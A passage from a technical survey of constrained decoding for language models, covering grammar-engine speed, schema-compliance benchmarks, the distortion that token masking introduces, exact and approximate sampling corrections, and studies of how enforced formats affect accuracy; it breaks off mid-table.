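Each mask took 2.2 to 2.6 microseconds, whatever the grammar or vocabulary. The fastest competing engine, LLGuidance, needed about 72 microseconds for JSON schemas and between 800 and 1,800 for Java and SQL. But preparing the grammar took 28 to 53 seconds for an average JSON schema, about 8 minutes for Java, and up to 80 minutes and 255 gigabytes of memory for SQL. For a JSON schema, the time saved over LLGuidance makes up for the preparation after 20 to 40 seconds of generation. The method only accepts deterministic grammars, in which the parser never has to follow two readings at once, but these cover most programming languages.

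For a single user with a JSON schema, the difference hardly matters, since 72 microseconds is around 1% of the 6 milliseconds an 8-billion-parameter model needs to generate a token. It matters more when a server handles many requests together, because computing 256 masks one after another at 72 microseconds each takes about 18 milliseconds per step, which may be longer than the model needs.

Speeds from different tests are hard to compare. Dong, Ruan and colleagues measured under 40 microseconds per mask for XGrammar on JSON schemas. Li and colleagues measured averages of 26 to 54 milliseconds, at least 650 times as long, but they used different schemas and a later version of XGrammar with a different parser. An operator with an unusual grammar should therefore measure the delay on that grammar.

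Newer work tries to speed up existing engines and to support grammars that change. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) groups tokens that behave identically under a grammar so that an engine checks only one token per group, which reduced the overhead on complex grammars by a factor of 9 to 45. *XGrammar-2* (2026) is designed for applications that send new grammars while the system is running. The original XGrammar handled these poorly because it prepared every grammar in advance. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) covers new grammar rules that arrive partway through the model's answer.

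### How the engines perform on real schemas

JSONSchemaBench tests whether engines enforce the schemas that people actually write. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from public code repositories, function-calling data and the configuration files of widely used software. They compared four open-source engines (Guidance, Llama.cpp, XGrammar and Outlines) with the structured-output features of OpenAI and Gemini. Each open-source engine constrained Llama 3.2 1B, which produced one answer per schema by greedy decoding. They counted an attempt as a failure if either preparing the schema or generating the answer took more than 40 seconds.

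The table shows the share of schemas that the engine accepted and the answer then satisfied. GitHub schemas are classed as easy, medium or hard by number of fields, and hard schemas have 100 to 500 fields.

| Schemas | No engine | Guidance | Llama.cpp | XGrammar | Outlines | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 95% | 93% | 95% | 89% |
| GitHub, easy | 65% | 86% | 75% | 79% | 59% | 29% |
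| GitHub, medium | 38% | 69% | 57% | 52% | 29% | 12% |
| GitHub, hard | 13% | 41% | 39% | 28% | 3% | 9% |

The OpenAI column isn't directly comparable, because a different model wrote the answers. Its low figures come mostly from schemas that OpenAI refused. It accepted only 9% of the hard schemas, but every answer to those complied. XGrammar accepted 69% of them, but only 41% of the answers complied. An operator who can simplify a schema may prefer a refusal, since it shows in advance that something is wrong. Outlines failed mainly because it timed out. Some common features, such as a minimum or maximum number of list items, took it between 40 seconds and 10 minutes.

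One answer per schema cannot show that an engine enforces the whole schema, because the model may happen to obey a part that the engine ignores. Geng and colleagues also used the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which has 45 categories of tests with examples of valid and invalid JSON. XGrammar accepted invalid JSON in at least one test in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one. But Guidance failed to process at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with 3 for XGrammar. Even Guidance passed every test in only 13 categories.

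Constraints can also make generation faster with some engines. On schemas that all the compared engines could handle, Llama 3.1 8B took a median of 15 to 17 milliseconds per token without an engine and 6 to 9 with Guidance, which skips the model whenever only one continuation is possible. With Llama.cpp and Outlines, it took 27 to 47 milliseconds. Accuracy did not fall on the benchmark's three reasoning tasks, and on school mathematics problems it rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%. Other studies have found losses in accuracy.

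These results date from early 2025, and the engines have changed since. Li and colleagues' 2026 test suggests that most failures come from translating a schema into a grammar. They kept only schemas whose translated grammar accepted every valid example and rejected every invalid one. On these, XGrammar, LLGuidance and parser stack classification each handled at least 99.6% of the samples correctly.

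### What masking guarantees

If the engine is exact, every completed output follows the grammar. *Decode-Time Grammars* adds that this does not guarantee that the model will complete its output or that the content will be right.

The engine may not support part of the schema. If a schema says that a quantity must be at most 10 and the engine ignores numeric limits, the model can still write 5,000. When vLLM first adopted XGrammar, XGrammar could not enforce numeric ranges or text patterns, so vLLM sent schemas that used them to Outlines instead. In one test set of 100 schemas, Li and colleagues had to rewrite six before they could translate them into grammars. They could not translate another five at all, and for those they enforced only the general grammar of JSON. A separate program that validates the finished output against the original schema will catch these failures, though the model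 will occasionally have to generate the output again.

A length limit can cut the output short. The generation loops described by Willard and Louf and by Koo and colleagues run for at most a fixed number of tokens. With a limit of four tokens, the example above would end as `{"ok":true`, which is not valid JSON. Every token in it was allowed, but the mask only ensures that a valid ending exists, not that the model reaches it within the limit. Long free-text fields make this failure more likely because the grammar doesn't limit the length of text inside the quotation marks. The operator can raise the limit, cap the length of each field in the grammar, or treat any answer without an end marker as a failure.

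An engine that rejects valid output still guarantees that whatever it accepts is valid, but it prevents the model from giving some correct answers. In Li and colleagues' test, an engine called Formatron accepted only 67% of valid SQL queries because it rejected those that gave a column a new name. A model using such an engine has to find another way to answer, and that answer may be worse.

Finally, the grammar may be looser than the rule the operator intends. One pattern Koo and colleagues used in their speed tests describes dates as a four-digit year, a month that begins with 0 or 1, and a day that begins with 0 to 3, so it permits the 39th day of the 19th month. A general JSON grammar is looser still if the operator needs particular fields. Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model in Li and colleagues' tests, gave the correct object for 29.3% of requests with a general JSON grammar and 56.6% with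 a grammar made from each request's schema.

A stricter grammar can enforce only the rules that a grammar can express. A query can be grammatically valid SQL and still use a column that does not exist in the database. Scholak and colleagues gave their parser the names of all tables and columns, so it could reject `cell_phone` when the column's actual name was `cell_number`. They then added checks that each column belonged to one of the tables in the query. For a question about car makers and models, their model had written a query that used a `model` column from the `car_makers` table, which has no such column, and only these checks caught the mistake.

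## How blocking tokens changes the model's choices

Masking blocks invalid answers, but it also changes how often the model gives each valid one. For example, suppose the rule is "no commas". A model usually puts a comma after "However" at the start of a sentence. The mask allows "However", since a sentence can continue without a comma, but then blocks the comma, so the model has to continue in a way it rarely would otherwise. If the model wrote without the mask and someone discarded every sentence with a comma, few of the remaining sentences would start with "However".

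### Two distributions over valid answers

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the answer *x*, and let *Z* be the total probability of all valid answers. Keeping only the valid answers from free generation produces each valid *x* with probability

*p*(*x* | valid) = *p*(*x*) / *Z*

This is the conditional distribution. An answer that was twice as likely as another before the constraint is still twice as likely after it.

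Masking rescales the probabilities at every step instead. Let *α*ₜ be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step *t*. Blocking the other tokens divides each allowed token's probability by *α*ₜ, so a valid answer of *n* tokens has the masked probability

*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / (*α*₁ × *α*₂ × … × *α*ₙ)

*Z* is the same for every answer, but the product of the *α* values varies from answer to answer. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) identifies this product as the source of the distortion. Answers gain the most probability when they pass through steps where the model gave invalid tokens a high probability.

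Suppose an answer can start with one of two tokens, A or B. The model prefers A, but after A it rarely reaches a valid ending.

| First token | Probability | Chance of a valid ending | Probability × chance | Share under masking | Share in the conditional distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% | 9% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 10% | 91% |

Token A and the alternative token can both lead to a valid answer, so the mask allows both, and the model picks A in 90% of cases. Valid endings are rare after A, but the mask then forces the model to produce one. Greedy decoding with a mask would pick A every time.

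The table also shows how to correct the choice. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses Φ for the chance that the model would reach a valid ending if it continued freely after a given token. Multiplying each allowed token's probability by its Φ, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the exact conditional distribution. Masking is equivalent to setting Φ to 1 for every allowed token.

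### When the distortion is negligible

Nie and colleagues proved that masking is exact at a given step if and only if Φ is the same for all allowed tokens. This can be true even when the mask blocks every token the model prefers. In the previous section's example, the mask blocked `Sure` and `yes` but left the relative probabilities of `true` and `false` unchanged, and masking is exact there if the model is equally likely to close the object properly after either.

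*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that the distortion is also small when the model would nearly always have followed the rule anyway. If the allowed tokens hold at least 99.9% of the probability at each of 100 steps, the product of the *α* values is at least 0.905, and masking changes no answer's probability by more than about 10%. Describing the format in the prompt should therefore reduce both the distortion and the number of blocked tokens.

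Nie and colleagues measured the distortion with the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same answer. In the example above, it is at least 0.81. For Qwen3-8B, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings. It was small for a permissive pattern (any number of *a*s followed by any number of *b*s) but reached 0.996 on balanced brackets with limited depth and length.

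The bracket result needs some caution because Qwen3-8B wrote a valid string only about once in ten million unconstrained attempts, and the relative probabilities a model assigns to answers it almost never gives may not be worth preserving. The conditional distribution can also favour short answers, because every further token is another chance to break the rule. In a simulation with a toy model, valid bracket strings averaged 2.8 characters under the conditional distribution and 5.9 under masking. An operator who wants long, complete answers might prefer masking.

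### Why exact sampling is hard

Computing Φ for one token means adding up the probabilities of all valid endings that could follow it, and the number of possible endings grows exponentially with their length. Nie and colleagues proved that for context-free grammars, even with a model that ignores the preceding text, this is at least as hard as counting the grammar's strings of a given length, a problem with no known fast exact solution.

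Computing Φ remains difficult even with a simpler grammar, because a language model gives probabilities only for the next token, not for whole sets of endings. If the valid answers are few enough to list, software can compute Φ by scoring every one. Nie and colleagues did this for JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid strings and reduced the distance to practically zero. For larger sets, the available methods either discard invalid answers or estimate the correction.

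### Discarding invalid answers

Plain rejection lets the model write without constraints, checks the result and starts again if it is invalid. The accepted answers follow the conditional distribution exactly, and any checker can be used, including a learned classifier if its mistakes are acceptable. The average number of attempts is 1/*Z*, which is about ten in the A and B example. This number rises steeply with length. If each token has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, a 500-token answer takes about 150 attempts on average. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for test files for the database program SQLite, and only 2 of 500 satisfied the required grammar.

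Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates Φ from earlier answers. As Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues explain, its algorithm, ASAp, starts by assuming that Φ is 1 everywhere, so the first answer uses ordinary masking. At each step it records how much probability the grammar blocked and lowers the estimates for the tokens that led there. If all the blocking after A happened at the next token, one answer starting with A would reduce A's estimate to 0.01, and the next answer would start with B 92% of the time.

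Real grammars have far more branches, and ASAp can correct its estimate for a branch only after visiting it, so it can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. Its first 100 SQLite files were further from the conditional distribution than files generated with masking. In a test in *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a single answer took about 84 minutes on a full SQL grammar.

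Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, start from a version of ASAp that removes each failed text from the distribution and restarts from the first token. Their own method, AprAD, goes back only part of the way, using a rule from speculative decoding, a technique in which a large model checks tokens drafted by a small one. AprAD compares each token's probability before and after the removal of the failed text. If the probability has fallen to 80% of its old value, for example, AprAD keeps the token with a probability of 80%. At the first token it does not keep, it picks a replacement and continues from there. Removing one failure barely changes the early tokens' probabilities, so AprAD usually keeps most of the text.

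AprAD is faster than ASAp but less exact. Melcer and colleagues simulated a model that writes three letters, each equally likely to be A, B or C, and banned every string starting with A except AAC. AAC should make up one in 19 answers, but with masking it makes up one in three. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the ideal distribution, which is zero for a perfect match, was 0.38 for masking, 0.15 for AprAD and 0.001 for ASAp. When they banned all but four of the 27 strings, ASAp ran the model 3.6 times per token of output, compared with 2.1 for AprAD and 1.7 for masking.

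"Approximately Aligned Decoding" also tests Mistral 7B on writing short texts without a given vowel. One example was a summary of the history of artificial intelligence without the letter "a". Masking produced misspellings such as "computionl" and Cyrillic letters that look like the banned one. The test stopped each method after 2,000 runs of the model, and ASAp returned only "History of Intelligence", while AprAD wrote a fluent paragraph.

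*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (CARS; Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) makes rejection more efficient. CARS lets the model write without a mask. At each position the model reaches, the grammar engine lists all the invalid next tokens, and CARS removes their probability from every later attempt. In the A and B example, one failure after A could remove 99% of A's probability, which would raise the acceptance rate from 10% to 91%. Every sample is exact, because CARS discards invalid answers and never changes the relative probabilities of valid ones.

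CARS works poorly when each failure rules out very little. If a rule concerns only the twentieth token, the model writes nineteen tokens freely before it can fail, and the next attempt will probably differ somewhere in those nineteen.

### Weighting several answers at once

Sequential Monte Carlo generates several answers in parallel, called particles, and moves computation towards the promising ones. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed it for constrained generation, at a cost similar to beam search. The version in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) repeats three steps:

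1. Extend each unfinished particle by one token, using a mask.
2. Multiply the particle's weight by *α*ₜ, the probability that the model gave to all the allowed tokens together.
3. If the weights have become very uneven, draw a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to weight. Heavy particles are copied and light ones tend to disappear.

The weight of a finished answer is the product of its *α* values, which cancels the factor by which masking inflated its probability. With ten particles in the A and B example, on average nine start with A and end with a weight of 0.01 each, and one starts with B and ends with a weight of 0.9. B's share of the total weight is then 0.9 / 0.99, or 91%.

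The weights can only adjust the chances of answers that appear among the particles. In 35% of runs, none of the ten particles starts with B, so the final answer must start with A. Across all runs, the final answer starts with B about 61% of the time. With 50 particles, the chance that none starts with B falls to 0.5%.

### Rules about meaning

A mask has to cover the whole vocabulary at every step, so it suits only rules that are quick to check. Sequential Monte Carlo checks only the text that each particle contains, so Loula and colleagues could add slower checks to the particles' weights. A particle that fails a yes-or-no check gets a weight of zero.

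In their SQL test, the added check caught columns from the wrong table, as Scholak and colleagues' parser did. In another test, where the model translated a description of a block-stacking goal into a formal language, the check simulated a known plan and compared its result with the goal written so far. For Python tasks, the check ran the finished lines of a partial program on a test case and looked for errors. No context-free grammar can describe what a program does when it runs. The checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, partly because many ran only at the end of a clause or statement.

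The table shows average scores with Llama 3.1 8B and ten particles. The SQL and goal scores are accuracies, and the molecule score measures how much a generated molecule resembles a drug.

| Task | No constraint | Masking | Masking with corrected weights | Sequential Monte Carlo with added checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-stacking goals | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.419 |
| Molecules | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 0.577 |
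| SQL queries | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.597 | 0.620 |

Most of the improvement on goals and molecules came from the added checks and resampling. Correcting the weights alone did not improve results on goals, and Loula and colleagues describe its overall effect as modest. The simulation also gives the system information about the right answer that an operator may not have in practice.

A second language model could supply a fallible check for a rule such as "nobody gets hurt".

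### Checking fewer tokens

Some checks are too slow to run on the whole vocabulary, as a full mask requires, but fast enough to run on a few tokens. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that draws one token from the model and checks only that token. If the token fails, the method removes it and draws again from the rest. Suppose the model gives a forbidden token a probability of 0.99 and the only allowed token 0.01. Drawing without removal would take 100 attempts on average, but this method needs at most two. It typically checked two or three tokens per step.

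The chosen token has the same distribution as under masking, so the distortion remains. To correct it with sequential Monte Carlo, the method needs *α*ₜ, which it cannot compute without checking the whole vocabulary. It estimates *α*ₜ by continuing to draw until it finds a second valid token. The estimate is (1 − *ψ*) / (*n* + 1), where *ψ* is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success and *n* is the number rejected in both rounds combined. A single estimate can be far off, but its expected value equals *α*ₜ, which is all sequential Monte Carlo requires.

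On a set of patterns too complex for a finite automaton, drawing and checking tokens took 0.13 seconds per answer, compared with 6.9 seconds for computing a full mask. On JSON schemas, Llama 3.1 8B produced a valid document 68.3% of the time without a constraint, 78.1% with step-by-step checking, and 90.3% with the weights added. The time per answer rose from 2.4 to 3.8 and then 10.5 seconds. Part of the gain from adding the weights arose because the checker was weak and could not detect every schema violation until the document was finished. On molecules and patterns, where the checker could determine exactly whether an unfinished text had a valid ending, the weights did not improve results.

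### Revising a valid answer

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo to repeatedly revise an answer generated with the mask. Each revision cuts the answer at a random position and generates a new ending, again with the mask. The method then accepts or rejects the new version using a rule that favours answers with a higher probability under the unconstrained model and corrects for how likely masked generation was to propose them. *Z* cancels out of this rule, so the method doesn't need to compute it.

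The simplest variant always rewrites the whole answer. It accepts the new answer with probability equal to the new answer's product of *α* values divided by the old answer's, capped at 1. In the A and B example, it always accepts a change from A to B but accepts the reverse only 1.1% of the time. After ten revisions, the answer starts with B about 66% of the time. Stopping early leaves some distortion, but every intermediate answer is valid.

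Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues tested the method on fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running a program on many automatically varied inputs. They gave a fuzzer 100 SQLite test files and measured what share of SQLite's branches it reached in an hour. It reached 28.3% with files generated by masking, 29.9% with ASAp and 33.7% with the best Markov chain variant. The variants closest to the conditional distribution reached slightly fewer branches than the other variants, so closeness to that distribution does not fully explain the gain.

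### Accuracy and cost compared

Parys and colleagues compared most of these methods on 1,034 database questions, using Llama 3.1 8B. An answer counted as correct if its query returned the right data.

| Method | Correct | Answers generated per question |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Plain rejection | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |
| Markov chain | 56.9% | 10 |
| Adaptive weighted rejection with sequential Monte Carlo | 56.7% | 10 |

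CARS gained about five points, close to the four points that Loula and colleagues and Lipkin and colleagues each found on the same questions. The distortion is therefore measurable, but it explains only a small part of the accuracy that models can lose under format requirements. Plain rejection did almost as well as any other method here because the model wrote valid SQL about half the time. An operator whose model succeeds that often can get most of the benefit by generating without a mask and retrying after a failure.

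Rejection is impractical when valid answers are rare. CARS needed 440 attempts to collect 100 valid XML files for fuzzing, and plain rejection failed to collect that many in 2,000. The fuzzer covered about 7,985 lines of code with the files from CARS, 7,965 with those from the Markov chain method and 7,115 with those from masking. On a harder SQLite task, even CARS could not produce 100 valid files from the Qwen models within 2,000 attempts.

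Two methods from 2026 do most of their computation in advance. Özgü and colleagues collected 1,000 unconstrained answers for each grammar and trained a small model on them to predict Φ from the parser's current state and the candidate token. Across 14 small grammars, their method was four to five times closer to the conditional distribution than masking, measured by KL divergence. The faster version took 2.5 seconds per answer, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. It was closer than masking on three of four SQL queries and further away on the fourth.

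*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) combines a finite automaton that encodes the rule with a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical model that makes the chance of a valid ending easy to compute. With this combination, sequential Monte Carlo needs far fewer particles. Unlike ordinary masking, the method also guarantees a valid answer within any given token limit.

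## Why a valid output can still be wrong

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* gives an example in which a model had to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 while a mask restricted its output to a JSON object with the single field `answer`. The model returned `{"answer": "27"}`, which is valid, but the solution is 14. Dividing both sides by 3 gives 2*x* − 1 = 27, so the model appears to have stopped after the first step. Without the mask it would normally have written out its working, but this format has no field for that. The sampling corrections in the previous section cannot restore the working, because they only choose among valid outputs.

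*The Constraint Tax* tracks the share of outputs that are valid, the share that are correct regardless of form, the share that are both, and the share that are valid but wrong. Software can detect an invalid output and ask for another, but it will store or act on a wrong answer in a valid object because it cannot detect the error.

### Errors that a mask can repair

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 14 tasks, such as extracting receipt fields or writing function calls. Each model answered by greedy decoding, once without a grammar engine, once with Outlines and once with XGrammar. With either engine, every output was valid.

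| Model | Valid, no engine | Content accuracy, no engine | Content accuracy, Outlines | Content accuracy, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 87.1% | 92.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 77.1% | 92.9% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 77.7% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 92.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |

The engines also improved the content of four of the five models' outputs. On the receipt task, Qwen3 0.6B and Phi-4-mini had extracted the prices correctly but wrote them as text, such as `"4.98"`, where the schema required a number. The engines fixed this just by blocking the quotation mark.

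A mask did not help when the model left out part of the task. One prompt required two function calls, a web search and an email, but Qwen3 0.6B wrote only the search, with or without an engine. The schema required at least one call, so a list with a single call was valid.

A stricter schema could require two calls, but it could not ensure that the second was useful. With XGrammar, Llama 3.2 1B wrote both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan's scoring gave this output full marks because it checked only that the right functions and parameters were present.

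With only 14 tasks and one run of each, one failed task lowers a model's score by 7 points, so the small differences between the engines mean little. The benefit of the mask is clearer. The 1B model with a mask beat the 3B model without one, though the same mask raised the 3B model's score too.

### When a mask lowers accuracy

The main experiment in *The Constraint Tax* tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems. The problems covered arithmetic, joining the last letters of words, tracking who holds an object, true-or-false logic and calendar requests. One condition asked for JSON in the prompt, while another enforced a JSON object containing only the answer.

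| Outputs | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

A program reading these outputs would have received almost as many usable right answers with the mask as without it. Without the mask, 38.5% of outputs were invalid, and the program could have detected and retried those. The mask mainly turned such failures into valid but wrong answers, which the program could not detect.

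Accuracy fell most in arithmetic, from 32.2% to 5.3%. On the logic problems it fell by only 3.5 points, and the share of outputs that were both valid and correct rose from 27.2% to 33.3%, because the models had often put the correct value in a malformed object. Results also varied by model. Qwen2.5 1.5B lost 20 points of accuracy and Qwen2.5 3B fell from 39.0% to 23.7%, but SmolLM2 1.7B, which had done badly when the prompt only asked for JSON, improved.

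In a separate test, Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5% of the entries right when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0% when a mask enforced it. Every output was valid under both conditions, so parsing errors cannot explain the difference. Of the 104 wrong entries under the mask, 102 were wrong only in the meeting's duration. In one case, a request for 30 minutes with Leo became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

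This failure is strange because the request states the duration and the model only has to copy it. Unlike arithmetic, copying needs no intermediate steps, so it shouldn't suffer when the format allows only an answer. The errors are concentrated in one field, so they look more like a clash between this model and this particular schema or engine than a general loss of ability. The 43.5-point drop is therefore a poor guide to how other schemas will affect accuracy, but it does show that an operator who checks only validity can miss a drop that large.

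The engine can also affect a model's score. With the same schema, SmolLM2 scored differently on vLLM and on SGLang, another program for serving models, while the two smaller Qwen models scored about the same on both.

### The argument over *Let Me Speak Freely?*

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the wider debate about format and reasoning. It reported a significant decline in reasoning when models had to answer in formats such as JSON and XML. One task was to join the last letters of four names, so that "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives "NRDN". Llama 3 8B scored about 70% on this task in ordinary text and under 10% in JSON.

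In November 2024 .txt, the company that makes Outlines, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt first objected that the prompts differed between the two conditions. The JSON prompt for the last-letter task told the model to "use the tool" but did not mention JSON, name the fields or describe any tool, so a person reading it could not have worked out what to produce.

Kurt also objected to Tam and colleagues' use of a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract answers from ordinary text. Kurt scored one set of recorded answers in three ways. The share scored as correct was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with Claude, and 61% with a looser set of patterns, which accepted answers such as "e-S-S-E" that the strict one missed. A comparison between formats can therefore depend heavily on how strictly each is scored.

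Kurt then reran three of the tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. The new JSON prompt for the last-letter task showed a complete example, and its schema put a `reasoning` field before the `answer` field.

| Task | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

.txt has a commercial interest in this result, and the gains are small. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so four points amount to six questions. The reruns are stronger evidence that a mask can be harmless than that it helps. Castillo (2024) found the reply very convincing for Llama 3 8B but did not consider the matter closed, as the title *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* shows. Poor prompts probably caused most of the large drop that Tam and colleagues reported, but tests of one model on three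 tasks cannot show whether other models lose accuracy with good prompts.

### Separating the request from the mask

A model that answers in JSON under a mask has usually also been prompted to use JSON. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measures the effects of the prompt and the mask separately. It defines the format tax as a model's performance when it answers freely minus its performance when it has to use a format.

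Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. Each model answered both in free form and in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The formats included a section for reasoning before the answer, and the prompts described the format, gave examples of it, or did both. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which a model writes hidden working before its visible answer. They counted correct answers even when the formatting was broken, so the scores measure only accuracy.

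| Model | Accuracy when answering freely | Change with format requested | Change with format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |

Most of the loss came from the format request rather than the mask. With the fullest prompt, which included both a description and examples, the request lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered them by a further 1.6. Lee and colleagues also tested each of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, and found a statistically significant effect in 39. In 36 of those, the effect appeared with the request alone.

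Asking for a format seems to reduce accuracy by changing how much the model writes. In 71% of paired answers, the formatted one was shorter than the free one. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the format made the output much shorter or much longer. This held both with and without a mask.

About a quarter of the answers that were right without the required format became wrong with it. The format did not cause all of these changes, because Lee and colleagues sampled one answer per question at temperature 1, and even two answers without the format would sometimes disagree. The drop in average accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

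Writing quality also fell when Qwen3 32B had to write directly in LaTeX. A judge model's score for its texts dropped from 56.7% to 49.9%. Removing the markup before judging made no real difference, which suggests that the drop didn't come from the judge penalizing the markup.

### Exceptions to the format tax

Formats sometimes improved accuracy. Olmo 3.1 32B did better on logic puzzles in most formats because 16% of its free-form answers were guesses with no reasoning, and the formats made it fill in a reasoning section. Nemotron tended to start its free-form puzzle answers with a table, which it filled in before working through the clues, while JSON made it reason first. SmolLM3's gains on the science questions mean little, since its free-form answers scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

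Three of the four closed models showed almost no tax. When the prompt requested a format, average accuracy rose by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points for both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. Much of the gain came from the logic puzzles. The fourth model, the older GPT-5 nano, lost 5.2 points. Requesting a format therefore doesn't have to lower accuracy, though nobody outside the companies can tell whether the newer models avoid the tax because of their size or their training on structured outputs.

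GPT-5.4 nano also had the worst single result in the study. With an XML grammar enforced, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" without doing the calculation. With JSON enforced, its accuracy in mathematics rose slightly. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model on structured output in JSON and that the skill did not carry over to other grammars.

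### A conflicting result

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* makes the same three-way comparison on MATH-500, the competition problems Lee and colleagues used, but reaches the opposite conclusion.

| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% |
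| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% |

On average, the request lowered these models' scores by 3 points and the mask lowered them by another 20. In Lee and colleagues' results for JSON on the same problems, the request lowered scores by about 7 points and the mask by about 4 more. The difference cannot be due to a lack of space for reasoning, because the schema here also had a field for the solution steps.

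Unfinished outputs explain little of the loss. In a timing test on the same problems, 9% of the 1B model's masked outputs and only 2% of the 7B model's failed to fit the schema, yet the 7B model lost 28 points.

Scoring could explain more of the difference. Lee and colleagues first used a fixed program to extract the answers in mathematics, and it often missed correct answers inside formatted text. When they replaced it with a judge model, the average tax in mathematics fell from 10.1 points to 6.6. A strict scorer could similarly have exaggerated the effect of the mask. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 are also a generation older than most of the models Lee and colleagues tested.

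Testing both sets of models with the same schema and scorer would show which explanation is right. Until then, the claim that most of the loss comes from the request is well supported for Lee and colleagues' models but not established in general. An operator can find out which explanation applies to a particular model by running the three conditions on a few hundred questions with known answers.

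### Instruction tuning and field names

Schall and de Melo (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*. They gave eleven open-weight models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, questions about short passages and used Outlines to enforce a JSON answer. All six instruction-tuned models lost 2 to 11 points of accuracy. Schall and de Melo suggest that instruction tuning strongly biases a model toward answering in ordinary sentences, and that the mask forces it into wording to which it assigns a lower probability.

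They also write that base models often benefit from a mask, but their figures only partly support this. Llama 3 8B rose from 42.5% to 59.6% and Mistral 7B from 64.7% to 71.5%, while the other three base models fell, one of them from 72.0% to 38.0%. On IFEval, again, two of the five base models improved. The scoring for the reading questions may also have favoured free answers, since it accepted any output that contained the right phrase, even if the model had copied out a long stretch of the passage.

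The effect on multiple-choice questions was usually small, perhaps because choosing from a list is already a constrained task. Mistral's tuned version fell from 61.1% to 59.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But Phi-3 fell from 67.4% to 55.4%, so even simple formats can lower accuracy considerably for some models.

Field names also matter. A model generates each field's name before its value, so the name influences the text that follows. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* tests this by changing one field name from the neutral `steps` to an instruction to solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning. XGrammar enforced the schema, which was otherwise unchanged.

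| Model, on GSM8K | Neutral name | Instruction in the enforced schema | Instruction in the prompt's copy of the schema | Instruction in both |
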